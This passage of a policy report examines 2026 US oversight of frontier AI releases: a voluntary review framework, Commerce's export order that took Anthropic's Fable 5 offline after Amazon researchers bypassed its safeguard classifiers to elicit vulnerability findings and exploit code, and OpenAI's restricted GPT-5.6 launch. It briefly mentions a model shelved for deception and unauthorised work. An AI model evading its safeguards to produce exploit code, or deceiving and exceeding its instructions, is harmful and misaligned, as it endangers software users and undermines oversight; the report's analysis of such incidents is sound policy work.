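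Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the US lead over China. Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI czar David Sacks had reportedly spoken to him beforehand (The Washington Times, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026), citing Politico, lists all three as opponents of the draft and OpenAI as a supporter. Gizmodo notes that some reports attributed the cancellation to the top chief executives being unable to attend.

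Sacks reportedly told Trump that AI companies were already cooperating and that a federal review could slow them down and help China. He also feared that a voluntary framework would later become mandatory. According to WIRED's sources, he and AI companies warned that 90 days would be too burdensome for such a fast-changing industry. The Portland Medium reported that some companies preferred a period such as 14 days.

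The complaint about 90 days has some merit. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, so a model that spent the full 90 days with the government could have been out of date before any partner saw it. But 90 days was also a maximum, and Sacks's fear of a mandatory system applies equally to a 30-day review.

White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order. WIRED reports that they had help from executives at several of the largest AI companies, who told the administration it couldn't put off an order forever while models grew more powerful. Trump approved the new version on 1 June because he felt enough of the industry accepted 30 days. Anthropic publicly welcomed it.

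Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that Politico called the shorter window the AI industry's "latest victory" against heavier oversight. That is a fair description of the window, but parts of the industry also helped rescue the order.

A month is probably long enough for automated hacking tests, since a typical run in UK AISI's simulated company network took less than two days, even with the slower of the two Astra models. Fixing the flaws a model finds in other organisations' software may take much longer, and the partner preview would have to allow time for it.

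### A framework that the White House won't publish

On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework had been ready by its 1 August deadline. The official would not describe its contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

The order makes the benchmark classified, but Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is unclassified. The official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

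Companies reviewed the framework at the White House the next day. According to Forlini's sources, they were Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room. Axios reported in September that officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that saw the final text were largely relying on memory.

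Outsiders know the framework's contents only from unnamed people who attended or heard about these meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. One source described the definition as the government telling companies, in effect, "you know what I mean". Officials from several agencies would carry out the review.

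During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean that a developer's own staff might have to limit their use of the model while the government tests it. If so, the framework would cover internal use, which most release rules don't, but only for a month and only for companies that volunteer.

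Several groups have tried to get the text released. On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the review. It sued them on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). In a motion filed that day, it told the court that the agencies had not substantively responded.

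More than two dozen organisations wrote to Trump on 9 September. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the White House had not released the framework. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 13 October, and nobody appears to have published or leaked the full text since.

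### How much secrecy the review needs

The White House has offered little public explanation for keeping the framework private. Its best argument is that developers who knew the tasks in the benchmark could train a model to fail them, or prepare for them so well that the score meant little. Foreign intelligence services could also learn which attacks worry the NSA most. The coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology accepts in its letter that the government may have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework.

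The White House can also argue that the voluntary design is quick. Officials finished the framework in 60 days and can revise it as models change, while a statute might take years. A developer may also be more willing to share an unreleased model, its most valuable property, if it helped write the terms and trusts officials to keep its secrets. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasts this partnership with what it calls the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach".

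Most of this supports hiding test questions and company secrets, but it is a much weaker reason to hide the procedure. An attacker would gain little from knowing how a company submits a model, which agencies review it or how the company can question their findings. The coalition asked for this kind of information, including the framework's standards, requirements and structure, and said Congress needs it to write legislation.

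Vague definitions also make the system less useful to the government. A cautious developer may submit every new model, while a less cautious one may decide that none of its models qualifies, and neither would be breaking a rule. Outsiders couldn't tell which companies were cooperating. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling".

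The coalition also warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench them. Those companies can plan their launches around it and suggest changes, while a smaller rival may not know whether its next model is covered. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their discussions. The White House said it was talking to "many more" companies than the three that commented on the draft, and the fact sheet denies "picking winners and losers". The coalition gave no example of a company that had lost business because of the secrecy, but the White House could remove much of the concern by publishing the procedure.

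Other critics object to the arrangement itself. Representative Lori Trahan told Nolan that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency that people can question, not in the national security apparatus. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

### Open weights

Section 3 makes no exception for open-weight models, but Axios reports that the August framework excludes them. The framework also reportedly includes a promise that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

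The government gives up little with that promise, because nobody can recall published weights. Leaving these models out of pre-release review is a bigger concession, because testing could keep a danger from spreading only before the weights are published.

There is a practical case for the exclusion. Nolan writes that Washington worries most about open models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which a voluntary US framework would be unlikely to reach. If the framework covered open models, it would delay American developers but not their Chinese competitors. But the exclusion may not help American developers much. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval, and companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

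### Dangers that a cyber threshold misses

The order's benchmark would not measure whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, which a model could do without being good at hacking. The White House has since recognised these dangers in the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September, which covers biosecurity and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Testing for these dangers may also be hard to fit into 30 days, since Anthropic found that laboratory trials of biological risk could take longer than the gap between models.

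The threshold also leaves out how a model tends to behave. A benchmark of hacking skill could miss the deception and unauthorised work that helped persuade OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that is weak at hacking may still disobey its instructions. The threshold would also exclude models that could manipulate people on a large scale or automate AI research, unless they were also good at hacking.

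The reported August definition may be broader, since "national security risks" could include biological weapons and perhaps loss of control. Developers outside the meetings can't know whether it covers these risks without the text. CAISI can still test for other dangers under its own agreements, which the order leaves in place.

The review period also leaves a gap, even for cyber risks, because it is tied to a planned release and may never cover internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began. Yet the final framework that companies saw in August included no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios.

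## The export-control order that took Anthropic's models offline

Ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which included a disclaimer about licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let foreigners use two models it had already released. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. The public regained access to Claude Fable 5, the version meant for general use, on 1 July.

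### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Without such safeguards, anyone with an account could have used what Anthropic called the most effective model for finding and exploiting software flaws.

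Officials knew the launch was coming. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that nobody objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks.

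On Thursday evening, 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers described getting around some of those safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and wouldn't explain the threat. A source told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had received no earlier warning of such a threat. Both accounts could be true if the morning's talks concerned a flaw that nobody had yet called a threat to national security. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after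 a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

After informal pressure failed, the government turned to export law. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

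Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The requirement therefore covered a German engineer in California as well as one in Berlin. It exempted only US citizens, lawful permanent residents and organisations incorporated in the United States.

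Anthropic could be sure of complying only by cutting off every user, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals in the United States. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. To screen those requests, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of those companies' employees, and perhaps of their customers too.

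The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that barring them from the models could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Nationality was a poor match for the danger, because a jailbreak works for anyone who types it in. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital's security team would have lost access. Lutnick's order was based on nationality because export law is. Officials had already asked Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether, so they probably expected a complete shutdown, or at least did not mind one.

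The ban on users in allied countries alarmed some Europeans. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) argues that they should not read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, whether or not the security concern was sound.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over exports of civilian technology with military uses, and it lets the department send is-informed letters like the one Anthropic received. Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to require licences for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The usual concern was a buyer's possible link to weapons of mass destruction. Such letters often precede a public rule. Commerce had never before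 used one to bar almost every foreigner from a product.

The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. The text made the order's legal basis look weaker than some lawyers had expected. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that Commerce cited two provisions. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied it to people from every country without explaining what military-intelligence use he had in mind. The second is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

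On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick about that second provision. Their letter, Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asks whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they say the act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, partly answered at a House hearing in July, saying that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Commerce does not need their sign-off to issue an is-informed letter.

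A more basic dispute is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. The deemed-export rule covers a "release" of technology or source code. Someone who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. In 2016 Commerce said that potential access to technology is not by itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

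The department's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. If a competitor can rebuild part of the technology from enough answers, providing access starts to resemble releasing the technology. Harvard Law Review disputes this argument because the same could be true of ordinary software. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs.

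Rozenshtein suggests another route, through the export rules' definition of technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. A model's answers might meet that definition if they helped someone build a cyber-weapon. But Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves, and did not single out dangerous answers. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. The bill would probably be unnecessary if the law already covered such use.

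Commerce probably could restrict foreigners' access to the weights, because the weights are the technology itself, but its claim to authority over ordinary users was much weaker.

Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable, took that claim to court on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which made the request largely moot.

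### How serious the jailbreak was

Prompted by Amazon's researchers, Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic described the flaws as minor and previously known. It said the technique was essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic did not mention the exploit code until its fuller account on 30 June, so the finding was a little more serious than the company had first made it sound.

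Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

Some outside experts agreed with the company. Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter on 14 June urging the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

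The fullest public defence of the order came from David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. In his account, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's full cyber abilities. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the order after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that it is hard to call a bypass minor if it lets someone operate a cyber-weapon.

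Semafor's source also attributed the order to suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in its conversations about the jailbreak.

At the July hearing, Kessler said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the job of another part of the department and cited CAISI. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that's accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the original safeguards, which had prompted the order.

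Anthropic's comparison with other models shows that Amazon's demonstration gave an attacker nothing new. The comparison alone doesn't rule out that the same technique could have got more dangerous work out of Fable, which has abilities the weaker models lack. Anthropic says it could not. The company had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it says the technique got through only this outer "safety margin". Anthropic was judging its own product with a great deal of money at stake. But its case is stronger on the public evidence, because it described its tests and named the models, while officials publicly offered little beyond the claim that the flaw was grave.

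### What Anthropic changed to get the models back

Mythos 5 returned first. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now sufficient for "certain trusted partners" to use it. An annex to his letter listed the organisations that no longer needed a licence, and their foreign employees could use the model too. Bove puts the number of organisations at more than 100, made up of US companies and federal agencies.

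Fable remained blocked after Mythos came back. Mythos had fewer safeguards, but the government knew who would be using it. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This meant a cabinet secretary could remove any of the partners Anthropic had chosen for itself in April.

The company's negotiators included co-founder Tom Brown, while Amodei kept a low profile. People close to the talks said this reduced friction, according to The Next Web (2026). If so, personal relations may have somewhat influenced how long customers waited.

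Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying publicly that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". This is the language of a licensing authority, although Trump had signed an order disclaiming licensing only four weeks earlier.

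The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company warned that it would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained after the relaunch of tighter limits on coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions.

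Anthropic also promised the government more help with testing. Before releasing a model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with its engineers on hand. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to set aside computing power for government tests. These promises are not legally binding, and some of them continue earlier work.

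To avoid another argument over what counts as a serious jailbreak, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The June proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts work significantly faster |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
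| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many tries | One prompt, or a couple of tries, is enough |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on capability gain and probably on breadth. It might score fairly high on discoverability, since many programmers ask a model to read their code and fix the flaws. A severity scale therefore needs a rule for combining the scores, and the proposal didn't include one. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one an attacker is using against a power grid, Anthropic promised to start countermeasures as soon as it confirmed their severity. It did not suggest a score at which a government should step in.

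### The Pentagon's earlier quarrel with Anthropic

Many people doubted the official explanation because the government was already fighting Anthropic in court. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Anthropic's terms for military customers barred the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms for some time and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses".

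On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services. The court noted that the two threats contradicted each other, because using the act would have meant that the company was essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Formal designations under two statutes followed in March.

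The designations led to two conflicting rulings. On 27 August the California court held one of the designations unlawful. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that officials wrote after taking two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. Officials had also backed away from their main claim, that Anthropic could use a back door to tamper with Claude once the military had installed it. The court found that they had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had wanted to "make a public example" of it.

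On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, whereas the statute in the California case requires an "adversary". The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions does not pose that kind of risk, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling, but the designation remained in force, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation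 Upheld* (2026).

Neither designation stopped Anthropic from releasing a model to the public. But the appeals court's reading lets officials penalise a developer for limits it builds into a model, which is awkward for a government that also wants strong safeguards. The government punished Anthropic in March for restricting its model too much, then in June for not restricting it enough. An official could consistently want tight limits on strangers and none on the military, but the company's supporters understandably suspected that the government objected to Anthropic itself.

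Hegseth encouraged that suspicion when the June order came out, writing of Anthropic's expulsion from the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move." The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier disputes, and an official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

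Several facts count against retaliation as the motive. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's investors, and the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, issued the order. Commerce lifted it after the company improved its safeguards, and in the same month the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The California court that found retaliation was ruling on a different decision by different officials. On this evidence, retaliation is possible but unproven. Lutnick could have reduced the suspicion by giving his reasons in the letter.

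### Whether the order was justified

The best case for the order starts with the fact that Amazon raised the alarm. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power, so it had reason to keep quiet if the problem was trivial. Officials heard about the jailbreak two days after the model launched, and Anthropic said the model had gone out to hundreds of millions of people. In April, Anthropic had kept an earlier model, Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking abilities. Nobody could know how many others had already found the same jailbreak. Officials say they asked for a fix first. A mistaken halt would also be easier to undo than an attack on a bank or a power grid. Congress had not given officials a power designed for halting dangerous releases.

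This is a good argument for pausing Fable for a few days while testers examined Amazon's report, but a much weaker one for the order Lutnick sent.

He included Mythos 5, although the safeguards Amazon had bypassed were Fable's, and Mythos 5 lacked many of them. A weakness in those safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, who went without it for two weeks. Chinese access to Mythos might have been a reason, but by Anthropic's account officials didn't raise that concern in those talks. The government could also have made a narrower demand about Fable, asking Anthropic to send every security-related request to an older model until the testers had finished. Anthropic's eventual fix was a more targeted version of this. If the government really allowed only 90 minutes, the company had no time to build such a fix.

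The government acted quickly, taking about a day from Amazon's call to the shutdown. But it acted after the release, even though CEPA notes that the US and UK governments had both reviewed Fable beforehand. Lifting the order took 18 days.

Review was the weakest part of the order. Anthropic said on the night it was issued that it had received only verbal evidence, which gave it little to rebut. It repeated its view that government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute, and said that this order met none of the standards such a law should set. The House members asked Lutnick who could restore access and by what criteria, and requested an answer by 26 June, the day he partly eased the order. Anthropic, which had just filed confidentially to go public, also had strong commercial reasons to settle quickly instead of challenging the order in court.

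Afterwards Anthropic offered the government more access than before, so the threat did produce a kind of cooperation. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June executive order. One person familiar with the episode told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

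But Anthropic had already done much of what that path requires. It had told officials about the launch and let government testers attack the safeguards, and it still got the letter three days after release. A developer deciding how much to show the government before its next launch now has reason to fear a halt if it refuses, but little assurance that being open will prevent one.

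## OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. The White House had asked for the limited release, though no official had published an order requiring it. OpenAI agreed but said publicly that it disliked the arrangement. The model became available to everyone else 13 days later, on 9 July.

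### How an open launch became a limited preview

OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had held meetings at the White House in early June. But the company did not expect such severe restrictions, under which officials approved each customer.

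The White House's national cyber director's office and the office that advises the president on science and technology made the request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said that officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

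On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told his staff about the plan. He also discussed the model that day with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had sent Anthropic its export-control letter. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, describes what was probably the same conversation. It says OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials when Lutnick called and warned the company not to proceed without sign-off from more agencies.

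The preview covered all three versions of the model: Sol, the most powerful, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company had agreed to it because it considered this the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Altman called the limited preview "bad news" on X and said it replaced "the open access launch we were planning on", according to the Center for American Progress. He also wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports.

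It is unclear how much say the government had in choosing the partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials names and they gave feedback. All three descriptions could fit a process in which OpenAI proposed customers and officials could object. None of them mentions a customer that officials turned down, and OpenAI did not disclose who the partners were.

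On the same day, Lutnick allowed more than 100 organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic could therefore offer a model with fewer safeguards to about five times as many organisations as OpenAI could, even though only Anthropic was under a legal order.

### A clearance that the White House denied giving

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6. CAISI had carried out more tests, and OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*. Late that night, OpenAI announced that it would release all three versions on Thursday.

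A White House official disputed that companies need the government's permission to release a model. "No such permission is required or granted", the official told Axios, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

This is probably right as a matter of law, since Executive Order 14409 disclaims licensing and officials cited no statute that obliged OpenAI to wait. But it is hard to reconcile with what happened. OpenAI's announcement attributed the limited launch to the government's request. A week earlier, Lutnick himself had spoken of approving Fable 5.

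By the day of the release, Altman sounded much happier. He said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", and he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He may have meant it, but he would need the same officials' goodwill for his next model, so his praise is weak evidence that OpenAI had felt free to refuse.

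### Why OpenAI agreed

OpenAI's public statements show that the government asked for the limited preview and that the company would have preferred an open launch. They don't show that OpenAI agreed out of fear, which is an inference. The Center for American Progress considers it "certain" that OpenAI "took note" of what had happened to Anthropic, and it would be strange if OpenAI had not. Lutnick had shown that he could force a company to withdraw a model within a day. He didn't need to repeat the threat to OpenAI, which served foreign customers in much the same way as Anthropic. A preview lasting a couple of weeks was a small burden compared with a shutdown of unknown length.

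That explains how a request alone could delay a release, but OpenAI may not have agreed out of fear. It began working with officials on the launch before the Anthropic shutdown, and it wanted a say in the review framework, which agencies were still writing. It had also filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, and a public fight with the government could have put off investors. *The New York Times* reported, however, that the company might wait until 2027 to list.

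OpenAI also gave a safety reason. It said in its announcement that it chose a "phased release" partly because benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model. Roytburg and Nolan report that human testers were due to spend two more weeks attacking the safeguards. But the safety reason is hard to reconcile with Altman's "bad news". If OpenAI had wanted a phased release for its own reasons, it would be unlikely to have planned an open one. The government's request therefore almost certainly caused the limited preview. The threat of an export order probably made it easier for OpenAI to agree, but nobody has produced a document or a named witness to show this.

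### Whether this amounts to licensing

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has argued that since Mythos the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules", according to Roytburg and Nolan. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab has called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime".

Reddy argues in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the framework coerces developers through incentives. Officials help choose which partners get early access, so taking part becomes a commercial advantage. The benchmark is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. After what happened to Anthropic, Reddy thinks it unlikely that a developer would make the framework irrelevant by declining to take part and betting that officials won't escalate.

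The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the executive branch may need to act against a dangerous model, and that the order against Anthropic "may have been legitimate". It objects that one president can use this power in secret. It imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model but not the Democratic National Committee, or holding back a company when the president's family has invested in its rival. The think tank offers no evidence that anything similar happened with GPT-5.6, but the secrecy would make such favouritism hard to detect.

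It recommends that Congress consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would apply no matter which authority officials used, and would also cover open-weight models.

Each safeguard would help less in a case like GPT-5.6 than it seems to. A court can review an order, but OpenAI agreed to a request, so a statute would have to make officials disclose requests too. A judge would also struggle to reach a decision within 13 days. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a one-house veto, Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law. The president could veto the bill, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses to cancel the decision. A restriction that expired unless Congress renewed it would be a stronger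 check. These safeguards would matter much more for a halt that lasted months.

The libertarian Cato Institute worries more about the government's power over AI companies. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) warns that officials' power to sanction these companies has few clear limits, which endangers constitutionally protected expression. He thinks limits on the government are as urgent as limits on the companies.

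The officials' request was defensible. GPT-5.6 was ready five weeks before the deadline for the review framework, and Congress had passed no law covering such a model. Officials who believed it had Mythos-like abilities could allow its release, use the export rules again or ask OpenAI to wait. Asking did the least damage, because no customer lost a product already on general sale, as Anthropic's customers had, and about 20 companies could start using the model at once. Legislation could not have produced a negotiated delay that quickly, because Congress would have needed to foresee the problem and act before June.

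This justifies improvising once, but it is a weaker argument for repeating the process with every powerful model, since Congress can pass a law in advance giving officials a temporary power they can use quickly. Officials also never said publicly what OpenAI had to prove or when the preview would end, so a less cooperative company might have waited much longer.

### Informal coercion and the First Amendment

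Londoño's concern about expression has a long legal history. *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone, but in its notices it thanked distributors for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to see what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats". It also objected that no judge reviewed the lists. But it did not rule out officials consulting privately with distributors to help them comply with the law.

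In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not threaten government action to punish or suppress speech.

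To separate threats from persuasion, the Court looked at four factors that lower courts use, none of them decisive by itself. The evidence on GPT-5.6 is mixed on all four.

| Factor | Suggests coercion | Suggests persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Lutnick reportedly warned OpenAI not to proceed without more sign-offs | OpenAI described a request, and the White House described voluntary testing |
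| The official's authority | Lutnick's department had just used export law against a rival's models | The two White House offices that made the request do not regulate releases |
| How the company took it | Altman called the limited launch "bad news" | Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" |
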